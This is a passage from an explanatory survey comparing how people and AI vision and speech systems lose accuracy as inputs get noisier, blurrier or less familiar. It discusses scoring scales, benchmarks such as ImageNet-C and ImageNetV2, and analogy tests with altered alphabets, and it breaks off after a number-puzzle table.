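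The relative drop can mislead at both ends of the scale. In the guessing example, it is 74% for E and 58% for F, although both have lost all their ability. Subtracting the 25% guess rate from every score first would put both losses at 100%. Near the ceiling, a small relative drop can accompany a large proportional rise in errors. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, counts a severe failure when accuracy falls by more than a tenth of the clean score. F's fall from 60% to 50% would count, but E's fall from 95% to 90% would not, although E's errors double. *CHAOS* (2025), a test of chart reading, combines relative and absolute losses in one score, designed so that when two models lose the same number of points, the one with the lower clean score counts as less robust.

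Normalising can even move a crossover. Dividing each system's scores by its own clean score rescales each curve differently, so the argument that crossovers stay fixed no longer applies. A's and B's normalised curves both start at 100% and cross at about x = 1. A buyer who switched to B there would get more failures than with A until x = 2.5, where the unnormalised curves cross.

### ImageNet-C and the robustness that "barely changed"

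A well-known benchmark shows how much can hang on this choice. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took photographs from the ImageNet collection and corrupted them in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five severities each. They called the result ImageNet-C. For each corruption they added up a model's error rates over the five severities and compared the total with that of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012:

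corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates)

relative corruption error = (sum of the model's rises in error) / (sum of AlexNet's rises in error)

A "rise" here is the error rate on corrupted pictures minus the error rate on clean ones. Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE.

ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7%, so by this weighted average it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet. But its relative mCE was 105.0%, so its errors rose slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvement came mostly from better overall accuracy and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed".

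That conclusion depends on counting percentage points. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rate for each corruption. Multiplying that rate by ResNet-50's corruption error gives ResNet-50's error rate. The results for Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, are as follows.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
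| Accuracy with noise | 11.4% | 29.1% |
| Points lost | 45 | 47 |
| Relative drop | 80% | 62% |
| Growth in errors | 104% | 197% |
| Logits lost | 2.3 | 2.0 |

ResNet-50's decline is steeper by points and by growth in errors, while AlexNet's is steeper by relative drop and by logits. Over all 15 corruptions, the average accuracies imply a loss of about 1.6 logits for both networks, so "barely changed" is a fair description in logits as well as points. But ResNet-50 is clearly better by relative drop, at 49% against AlexNet's 63%.

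The same benchmark contains evidence that doesn't depend on the scale. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE (73.4% against 76.7%). DenseNet-121 must therefore have made fewer errors on at least one type of corruption, so their curves cross there.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) measures such reversals. It ranks models by accuracy on clean pictures, then on noisy ones, and records how many places each model moves. This avoids the problem of scale, but the result depends on which other models are in the ranking. The model ranked first on clean pictures cannot rise, and a robust model with no close rivals may not move at all.

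### Equal steps of noise are not equal steps for a person

How steep a decline looks also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. In one set of human tests, people could still recognise objects better than chance when a picture had 3% of its normal contrast, but not when it had 1%. That is a change of two percentage points, whereas the fifty-point change from 100% to 50% left people far above chance.

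Relabelling the stress levels changes the slopes, but it cannot change which of two systems does better on a given set of pictures, so a crossover stays at the same pictures. The choice of labels also affects whether blur appears harder on a machine than noise, because the two have no common unit.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, describe four problems with existing comparisons of people and image models:

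1. "Out-of-distribution" normally means unlike a model's training data. People have no fixed set of training data, so the term has no clear meaning for them.
2. Each distortion has its own severity setting, and the settings are not comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with unequal difficulty by dividing by AlexNet's errors, but to Xu and colleagues this only substitutes one arbitrary reference for another.
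3. Some pictures are so distorted that nobody can recognise them, and they reveal little about whether models resemble people.
4. A figure for how closely a model's errors match a person's means little without knowing how closely two people's errors match.

Their remedy is to measure each distortion by its effect on people. They convert human accuracy to logits, subtract the average for undistorted pictures, and divide by the standard deviation for undistorted pictures, a statistic known as Glass's Δ:

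Δ = (average logit with distortion − average logit without) / (standard deviation without)

In Xu and colleagues' data, the undistorted average was 2.14 logits and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowered people's average logit to the equivalent of 70% accuracy would score about −4.6, and one that lowered it to 50% would score about −7.6. The scores fell into four groups, which they call reference, near, far and extreme. People performed at chance in the extreme group, so Xu and colleagues left it out when comparing models. They addressed the fourth problem by dividing the agreement between models and people by the agreement between people.

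They applied this to 31 models and 14 types of distortion. They measured agreement by whether a model and a person got the same pictures wrong, and whether both gave the same wrong answer. People agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. Models trained on pictures and text together were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up a picture from small patches, resembled people more than vision transformers did under near distortions, but less under far ones. (The paper's introduction states the opposite, but its abstract and results agree with what is stated here.) An average over all severities would have hidden this difference between near and far distortions. People's error patterns depended more on how difficult the pictures were than on the type of distortion.

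These findings are about which mistakes models make, and a model can make human-like mistakes while making far more of them than people do. The scale's Δ values are calculated from people's average logit, so plotting that logit against Δ gives a straight line by definition. Researchers can therefore use the scale to measure how a model declines on pictures that people find increasingly hard, but not how fast people decline. The scale is also based on four people per condition, so some of the apparent differences in difficulty between conditions will be due to chance.

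### Giving people and machines the same test

Even with a good scale, the way testers choose and present the material can create a difference in slope. In 2016 Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average. The recognition rate of computer vision systems fell by only 0.14 on the same crops. The team concluded that people rely on features and processes that the systems lacked.

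But the team had picked those crops because people failed on them. Funke and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the search with a neural network in place of the people, cropping each picture until the network failed. The network's confidence in the right answer then fell by 0.99. An earlier study had found that people showed only a small drop on crops chosen for a machine. People and machines each decline steeply on crops selected for their own failures, so the original comparison is little evidence of which declines faster in general.

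Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from psychology between what a creature can do in principle and what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air. Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

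- *Limit machines as people are limited.* Some changes designed to fool a machine are too small to alter a single pixel on an ordinary screen, so people never get to see them. When researchers made the changes strong enough to fool networks fitted with a model of the human retina, the altered pictures also fooled people who saw them briefly.
- *Limit people as machines are limited.* A network may have to label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, a bagel or a starfish. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
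- *Adapt the task to each.* Psychologists reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because the same reward would not motivate them equally.

Adapting the task is hard to reconcile with Funke and colleagues' advice to keep conditions, instructions and procedures as similar as possible for people and machines. The right choice probably depends on the purpose of the test. To learn what people and machines can do, a researcher should adapt the test so that nothing irrelevant holds either back. An employer deciding whether people or a machine should read blurry forms should test both with the screens, instructions and deadlines of the actual job, even if these favour one side.

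Comparisons also need to account for differences in practice and incentives. Firestone describes networks that judged objects by their texture until researchers trained them on pictures in which only shape was informative. Similarly, a person seeing a strange distortion for the first time could be at a disadvantage against a model that has trained on it. Volunteers with nothing to gain from accuracy may also give up on the hardest items, which would make the human curve steeper for reasons unrelated to ability.

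Published human results often lack the detail needed to check any of this. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist to 115 human baselines used in AI evaluations and found shortcomings in how researchers ran and documented them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions, the resources allowed, and any differences from the AI's test. For a degradation curve, testers should report these details at every stress level, since a change in who takes part or how much they practise can move the human curve and any point where it crosses a machine's.

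## How do people and machines compare as images and speech get noisier?

In 2017, image-recognition networks matched people on clean pictures but fell far behind them on blurred or noisy ones. Networks trained on far more pictures have since caught up on most kinds of distortion, although many still do worse than people on blur. Speech recognisers have made similar progress, and some now beat human listeners in noise.

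### The early gap

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online to tell ten dog breeds apart in pictures with five levels of blur or five levels of noise. People had unlimited time and could see example pictures of the breeds on the screen. They got about 93% of clean pictures right. Three networks (VGG16, Inception and ResNet-50) did about as well on clean pictures but much worse on distorted ones. Retraining the networks on blurred or noisy pictures helped, but they still scored well below people.

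Part of this lead may come from the procedure. Each picture appeared first at its strongest distortion, and a milder version followed only if the answer was wrong. A correct answer also counted for all the milder versions. Someone guessing blindly among ten breeds would therefore score 10% at the strongest level but about 41% at the mildest, after five tries (1 − 0.9⁵). The networks went through the same steps, but under heavy distortion the original networks gave the same one or two answers to nearly every picture, and repeating a wrong answer did not raise their scores.

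The procedure cannot explain a lead at the strongest level of distortion, where everyone has a single try. In a second experiment, reported in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017), people kept a lead at that level. Eight people in a laboratory saw each picture for a tenth of a second and chose among eight easy categories, such as butterflies and elephants. They got 99.3% of the clean pictures right. Networks retrained on distorted pictures were almost as accurate as people at most levels of distortion but still did worse at the strongest.

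*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) measured how fast accuracy fell. In the noise experiment, five people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 everyday categories. The researchers made every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. A noise width of 0.1 means that each pixel changed by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

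| | No noise | Noise width 0.1 | Points lost | Logits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 46 | 2.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 48 | 2.2 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 51 | 2.3 |

VGG-16 lost about eight times as many logits as people did. It started nine points ahead of them and finished 31 points behind, so the two curves cross, and no change of scoring scale could make the declines equal. At a width of 0.03, VGG-16 had already fallen to roughly people's score without noise, so the curves cross near there. People's accuracy fell to about 46% at a width of 0.35, while VGG-16 fell that far at 0.10, GoogLeNet at 0.08 and AlexNet at 0.06.

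The result depended on the distortion and the network. When the researchers lowered the contrast instead, VGG-16 did about as well as people. At 1% contrast, where people were guessing, it still got 17.5% right. *Eidolons* are pictures scrambled to resemble something seen from the corner of the eye. At one intermediate strength of scrambling, people scored 75% and the networks averaged 38%.

People and networks also made different kinds of errors. When people could not make out a noisy picture, they spread their guesses over the 16 categories. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet labeled 92% of all pictures as bottles, and VGG-16 labeled 62.5% of them as dogs. A factory that sorts parts by camera might cope more easily with scattered errors than with a machine that puts everything in the same bin.

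Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, extended the comparison to twelve distortions and 82,880 human trials, with five or six people in most experiments. They tested ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People and networks did about equally well when the pictures lost their colour or had the wrong colours. People did better on the other ten distortions. Their lead was small for low contrast and two changes to the pictures' frequency content, and larger for noise, blur, rotation, eidolons and a filter that leaves only fine detail.

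### Training on the tested distortion

The 2018 study also tested whether training on distorted images would close the gap. The researchers trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of distortion, and every copy then beat people on that distortion by a large margin. The network's earlier weakness was therefore not due to its design.

However, the gains hardly carried over to other kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and to a person it looks much like the noise in the table above. Yet a network trained on either kind performed near chance on the other. Even networks trained on eight kinds of picture got only 11% to 14% right on the kind of noise left out of their training. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

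A later experiment found more transfer between types of distortion. Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, compared people with two old networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on 800 pictures that started out extremely blurred or noisy and gradually cleared. They recorded the most blur or noise at which each person or network could name the object. Training on blur made the networks more tolerant of both blur and noise. Training on noise helped a lot with noise and a little with blur, and training on snow, fog and rain helped less. Training only on mild noise helped much less than training on strong noise.

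The two studies seem to disagree about whether a network that has learned to handle blur can handle noise, but they may have looked at different parts of the curve of accuracy against noise. The 2018 training experiment tested each distortion at only one strength, which for noise was a width of 0.35. A network whose threshold had doubled from 0.06 to 0.12 would still be near chance at 0.35, so the test would miss the improvement. Parde and colleagues would detect it because they measured thresholds.

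A flat curve on a familiar kind of noise may show only that the developer trained on that noise. A buyer can learn more by asking what the training data contained, or by testing the system with a distortion the developer could not have anticipated.

### Larger training sets

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, with 90 people, 85,120 trials and 52 models. Twelve of their 17 sets of pictures used distortions like those of 2018, and the other five used changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes. The best models now beat people on average. These models included a *vision transformer*, a newer design that divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million pictures.

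The amount of training data mattered more than the design. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images, instead of the usual one million or so, closed much of the gap with people. People stayed ahead on five of the 17 sets, and of those five, only the blur set increased the distortion step by step. Xu and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that accuracy varied less across distortions for people than for models. A model can therefore exceed the human average and still have a weakness that people lack.

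These averages also give little information about slopes, because they combine all severities. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured performance across the whole range of severity. They tested 21 models and 7,718 people recruited online, using 14 corruptions. They used a standard formula for picture quality to score each picture from 0 (untouched) to 1 (no visible information left). The ImageNet-C benchmark covers only between 33% and 59% of this scale, depending on the corruption, and has hardly any pictures in the milder half for Gaussian noise, the grain typical of photos taken in poor light.

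For each model, Shen and colleagues calculated how much of the human curve it reproduced:

human-relative score = 1 − (area where the human curve is above the model's) / (area under the human curve)

A score of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as people at every stress level. No model reached 1 for Gaussian noise. The three best models overtook people only above about 0.85 on the stress scale, where human accuracy was falling quickly. The human lead was largest for blur, as in the 2021 data. Training on the tested distortion helped here too. Retraining a standard ResNet-50 on a small set of similarly distorted pictures raised its score on one type of blur from 0.64 to 0.83.

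The models' curves also crossed each other. Two sizes of the same vision transformer, DeiT-B and the smaller DeiT-S, were tested on the noise used in 2017. DeiT-B was more accurate up to a stress level of about 0.8, then fell rapidly to well below DeiT-S, so the smaller model was the better choice for very noisy pictures. People's accuracy declined at about the same rate under four types of noise, whereas most models did better on one type than on another.

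The 2021 and 2025 results differ on whether the best models have caught up with people. Participants in 2021 used calibrated screens in a laboratory, while those in 2025 used their own computers, which if anything should have put people at a disadvantage in 2025. The models differed too, and the 21 tested in 2025 did not include Noisy Student, which did especially well in 2021. In both studies, the networks' weakness was blur.

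### Distortions that are not on the web

A model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures has probably seen plenty of blurred and grainy ones, so its success on such pictures might be another case of training on the tested distortion. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions that are very rare online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller photographs, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. Each distortion has five levels of intensity.

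Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials. They had 2.5 seconds for each picture, much longer than in the earlier laboratory studies, and earned a bonus for high scores. The researchers compared the best person with the best model from a large collection. They scored about the same on mosaics, vertical lines and a glitch effect, though the best person beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on stickers, overlapping shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

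So the progress doesn't come only from having seen blur and grain before. But the comparison somewhat favours the models. The best model can differ from one distortion to the next, while a buyer has to choose one. The best was also picked from 58 vision models, while only 19 people took part. The researchers set the top strength of each distortion at the point where either people or one particular vision transformer fell to chance, so the choice of strengths could favour one side.

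As usual, training on the new distortions improved accuracy on them. A large vision transformer went from 25% to 67% on stickers and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, while its accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. The distorted pictures therefore still contained a good deal of information that the model had not been using.

### Multimodal models in 2026

Multimodal models can take a picture and a question about it and answer in words. Li and colleagues tested their distortions on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and found them challenging for these models too. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports results for ten newer models on questions about space and physics, with three strengths of grain added to the pictures. Five of the ten are shown here.

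| Model | Clean | Grain 15 | Grain 25 | Grain 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 34.4% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash lost nothing measurable, and Claude Opus 5 lost the most, about six points. The two were less than two points apart on clean pictures but almost eight points apart at the heaviest grain. Even so, the ranking changed little. The top six of the ten models kept their places, and only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped, from seventh to ninth.

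If the grain figures use the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a grain of 15 is about as strong as the noise that made VGG-16 lose 46 points in 2017. None of the ten models lost more than four points at that level. The 2017 pictures probably had lower contrast, which makes noise more harmful, but the sudden collapse under light noise seems to have disappeared.

It is harder to tell whether these models hold up as well as people, because the figures only compare models with one another. The heaviest grain is also only as strong as the mildest noise in Dodge and Karam's dog experiment, which went five times higher. The questions require reasoning too, and a model that misses one because it reasons badly about space would also miss it on a clean picture, so its curve can be flat even if its vision is poor.

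*DistortBench* (2026) tests both people and models, but on naming the distortion in an image rather than the object. Three people, judged by majority vote, recognised Gaussian blur every time but white noise in only 6 of 16 cases. The order of difficulty was markedly different for the models. Recognising blur is a different skill from identifying an object through it, so these results do not establish how fast people and current models decline as images get noisier.

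### A different kind of slope

Two systems can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) used these mistakes to compare people with 18 vision models. They took about 83,000 human trials from the 2018 study and 85,000 from the 2021 study. Their main comparison covers 73 matched contexts, each one version of one distortion on which both people and models were tested.

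The method comes from *rate–distortion theory*, the mathematics of compressing information when some errors are acceptable. The method treats a person or a network as a noisy telephone line, with the true category going in and the answer coming out.

1. Count how often the system answers each of the 16 categories when shown each of the others.
2. Infer a cost ρ for each type of mistake from these confusions. A system that often calls cats dogs but almost never calls them trucks gets a low cost for the first mistake and a high one for the second.
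3. Calculate the least information about the true category, in bits, that any system would need to keep its average cost at or below a level D. This is the frontier R(D).

In symbols,

R(D) = min I(X; Y), subject to the average of ρ(X, Y) being at most D

where X is the true category, Y is the answer and I(X; Y) is the information that the answer carries about the category. Allowing a higher cost reduces the information needed, so the frontier slopes downwards. Caglar and colleagues measure its slope at many points. They report the typical (median) slope, which they call β, and the variance of the slopes, which they call curvature. A straight frontier has zero curvature, and a frontier that bends sharply has a high one.

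CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than people, a difference small enough to be chance. But its frontier was about 1.4 times as steep as the human one and 1.9 times as curved, after converting from the paper's logarithmic scale. Networks that use only small patches of a picture had about 29 times the human curvature.

Vision transformers were the only family whose curvature did not differ detectably from people's. Caglar and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the transformers' design, which relates distant parts of a picture to each other. The training data or the training goal must matter too, because the version of CLIP in the 2021 tests was also built on a vision transformer.

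This β is the slope of a frontier that describes a system's confusions at a single stress level. It is the number of extra bits needed to lower the average penalty for mistakes by one unit. The degradation slope instead compares accuracy across stress levels, so CLIP's steeper frontier does not mean that CLIP loses accuracy faster than people do as pictures get worse.

Caglar and colleagues tested whether their measures predict how abruptly accuracy falls, using 285 system-distortion pairs. The frontier's slope added nothing once they accounted for accuracy. Higher curvature was associated with a more sudden fall under noise, blur and eidolons, but a smoother one when the images lost contrast or had their frequency content scrambled. The area under the frontier was a better predictor. Systems with a larger area tended to decline more smoothly, with a correlation of −0.41, though a smooth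 decline can still be steep.

The method is more useful for showing side effects of training. Networks trained on one or several of the tested distortions were more accurate than people and had about the same frontier slope, but less curvature. Networks trained on a distorted set of pictures had frontiers closer to the human ones than standard networks did, but were less accurate than people. No model or training method combined human-like curvature with human-like efficiency, so a system can become more accurate in bad conditions without its mistakes becoming more human-like.

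This need not be a drawback. If a person and a network fail on different pictures, each can catch some of the other's errors.

### Blurred mammograms

Makino and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, applied the same idea to breast-cancer screening. They removed fine detail from mammograms and compared the effect on radiologists with the effect on neural networks. They analysed two signs of cancer separately: microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) and soft-tissue lesions.

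For soft-tissue lesions, the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas they found suspicious. For microcalcifications, the comparison was inconclusive. The difference appeared only when the researchers analyzed the two separately, so a single curve for all mammograms would have hidden it. A hospital with an older, blurrier scanner would need to know which kind of lesion the network is likely to miss.

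### Speech in noise

Speech recognition offers less evidence about slopes, and the newest comparisons with people have opposite results. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), 29 people and several recognisers transcribed New Jersey licence plates from police-style radio speech damaged by digital transmission errors. People generally did better than Google's recogniser and the two versions of OpenAI's Whisper tested.

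*Too Good to Be True* (2026) found the reverse for speech in noise. Whisper and another recogniser, Parakeet, beat human listeners in every condition tested. The paper attributes this to their skill at predicting language and their training on large amounts of noisy speech. Language prediction could also explain the licence plate result, because surrounding words help a recogniser guess a word it could not make out, while the letters and digits on a plate offer almost no such help. However, the type of damage also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

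Whisper and Parakeet also followed the human pattern more closely than the other recognisers did. When scores were averaged within each condition, several Whisper versions correlated with human scores at 0.97 or higher, but for single recordings the correlation was only 0.82 to 0.87. Noise-removal software made both people and the two recognisers less accurate, so a recording that sounds cleaner is not necessarily at a lower stress level.

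The scoring hides cases where a recogniser invents text. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so added words can push it above 100%. Whisper sometimes invented enough text to distort the averages, and the researchers counted any recording with an error rate above 100% as zero accuracy. Suppose a recogniser transcribes nine ten-word messages perfectly and makes 30 errors on the tenth. Its average error rate is 30%, but with the cap its average accuracy is 90%. The cap makes the averages steadier, but an emergency dispatcher would want to know how often the recogniser invents a message, and whether this happens more often as noise increases.

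## What happens when the material is unfamiliar?

Testers can't add novelty to a question in measured amounts, as they can add noise to a picture. How unfamiliar a question is depends on what the system has already seen, and companies seldom publish their training data. The same question can be new to one model and familiar to another. It also becomes less novel whenever a developer trains on something similar, so a fixed test can become a weaker stress test from one year to the next.

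Researchers have tried three ways around this. Some collect a fresh test set the same way as an old one and measure how far scores drop. Others alter known problems step by step, which comes closest to a real stress scale. Still others invent entirely new tasks, but a new task has no familiar version for comparison, so on its own it yields a score and no slope.

### A second ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the photograph collection behind ImageNet-C. They collected pictures from the same website and roughly the same years, and gave paid workers the original instructions for checking the labels. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures. Every model they tested scored lower on it than on the original test set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points.

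| Model | Old test | New test | Points lost | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 to 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 to 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 to 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 to 65 |

The newest models lost slightly fewer points on the new pictures than the older networks did. If the drop had come from a decade of tuning models to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most, because they followed the most tuning. This comparison depends on the scale, however, since in logits PNASNet lost more than AlexNet (0.62 against 0.50). Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates,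 scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

Shankar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people to sort pictures into all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The people were equally accurate on the old and new sets, while every model was less accurate on the new one. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, people led the best model by 4 points on the old pictures and by 10 on the new ones.

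Some of the models' drop in accuracy comes from how the test is scored. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp, but the standard test accepts only one answer. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that about 48% of ImageNetV2 pictures have two or more valid labels, and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) traces a substantial part of the drop to such pictures. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the models' accuracy still fell when Shankar and colleagues accepted any correct label.

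### Effective robustness and accuracy on the line

For the models that Recht and colleagues tested, a straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this kind of line into a measure. They wanted to separate models that hold up well on new pictures from models that are just better at everything. *Effective robustness* is the accuracy a model has on the new test beyond what its old score predicts:

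effective robustness = new accuracy − b(old accuracy)

where b is the line fitted to ordinary models. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. Using the line above for b, the first should have scored 68.6% on the new test, so its effective robustness is +6.4 points. The second should have scored 79.7%, so its effective robustness is −3.7 points. Someone choosing a model for the new pictures should still take the second, which gets one more picture in a hundred right.

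Hardly any of the 204 models tested rose far above the line. Most of the exceptions on ImageNetV2 had been trained on much more data, and even these gained only about 1 to 2 points. One network trained on 300 million pictures ended up slightly below the line. Models trained to resist deliberate attacks did better on a test of neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But on the hardest frames, their accuracy averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the models they were derived from. Like system C, though to a lesser degree, they had flatter curves but failed more often.

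Robustness to artificial noise and blur predicted robustness to these natural changes weakly at best. Accuracy that holds steady as noise increases is therefore poor evidence that a model will perform well on pictures from a new source.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. (This is John Miller, not the Miller of the error-bar formulas.) They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data, on a scale much like logits. The points often fell close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite pictures taken in later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

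This supports using leaderboards to rank models. If every model fell exactly on a rising line, the model with the higher score on the old test would also have the higher score on the new one. However, an R² near 1 across scores from 35% to 83% doesn't show which of two models with similar scores will do better on the new test. PNASNet and NASNet-A were 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied on the new one, and a buyer is more likely to be choosing between those two than between PNASNet and AlexNet.

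Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the line. A serious one is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides for breast cancer detection, where the unfamiliar slides come from a hospital that stains and photographs its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. A hospital that picked its model by the familiar score would be choosing at random. Adding Gaussian noise to small pictures also broke the pattern. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another, so a model that scored higher than one from the other line on familiar photographs could score lower on unfamiliar ones.

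CLIP, the OpenAI model trained on captioned web pictures, is a later exception. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with ResNet-101 in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Both scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test, so a leaderboard based on that test would have ranked them equally. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, almost exactly what the line predicts, and CLIP scored 70.1%.

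In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found groups of models in which those more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on unfamiliar data. This happened on several data sets, including Camelyon17. They suggest that earlier studies missed the pattern because they tested too narrow a selection of models. Familiar accuracy seems to predict unfamiliar accuracy best when models have learned from similar data and the new material resembles the old. The prediction is least reliable when a model can succeed by learning a local feature, such as one laboratory's staining, that doesn't carry over to new material.

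### Altering known problems

A new test set gives only two points on the curve, but altering problems can give more. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) proposed *counterfactual tasks*, which keep the reasoning of a familiar task but change its usual assumptions. A system with a general method should do about as well on the altered version, while one that relies on having seen similar problems should do worse.

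Letter-string analogies are well suited to testing unfamiliar material. For example, if *abcd* changes to *abce*, most people say *ijkl* should change to *ijkm*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, beat the average of 57 university students on most types of these problems. In their paper *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that GPT-3 might be repeating patterns from its training data. They gave it problems with a shuffled alphabet, and it did badly.

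Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied how much they shuffled the alphabet, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters. They also replaced the letters with invented sequences of symbols. If *e* and *m* trade places, for example, the letter after *d* is *m*, so replacing the last letter of *abcd* with the next one gives *abcm*. They gave the same kinds of problem to 136 people and three GPT models, with the altered alphabet visible throughout.

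People's accuracy hardly changed as more letters were moved. The models' accuracy fell when the alphabet was altered, and fell sharply again with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. According to *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026), the GPT models got about 60% right with the normal alphabet.

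But the human curve is flat only for easy problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), a larger study, added complications such as reversing the second string or putting an *x* between its letters. With one complication, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 27%, and people also did much worse with symbols. With three complications, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 20%, and shuffling the alphabet made little difference to either because of a floor effect. Testing only the hardest problems would therefore have made people and models look equally robust to a strange alphabet.

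The same study has a clearer crossover on number puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule behind a three-by-three grid and fills in the blank cell. In one altered version, the blank could be in any cell instead of always at the bottom right. In another, symbols replaced the digits.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
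| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

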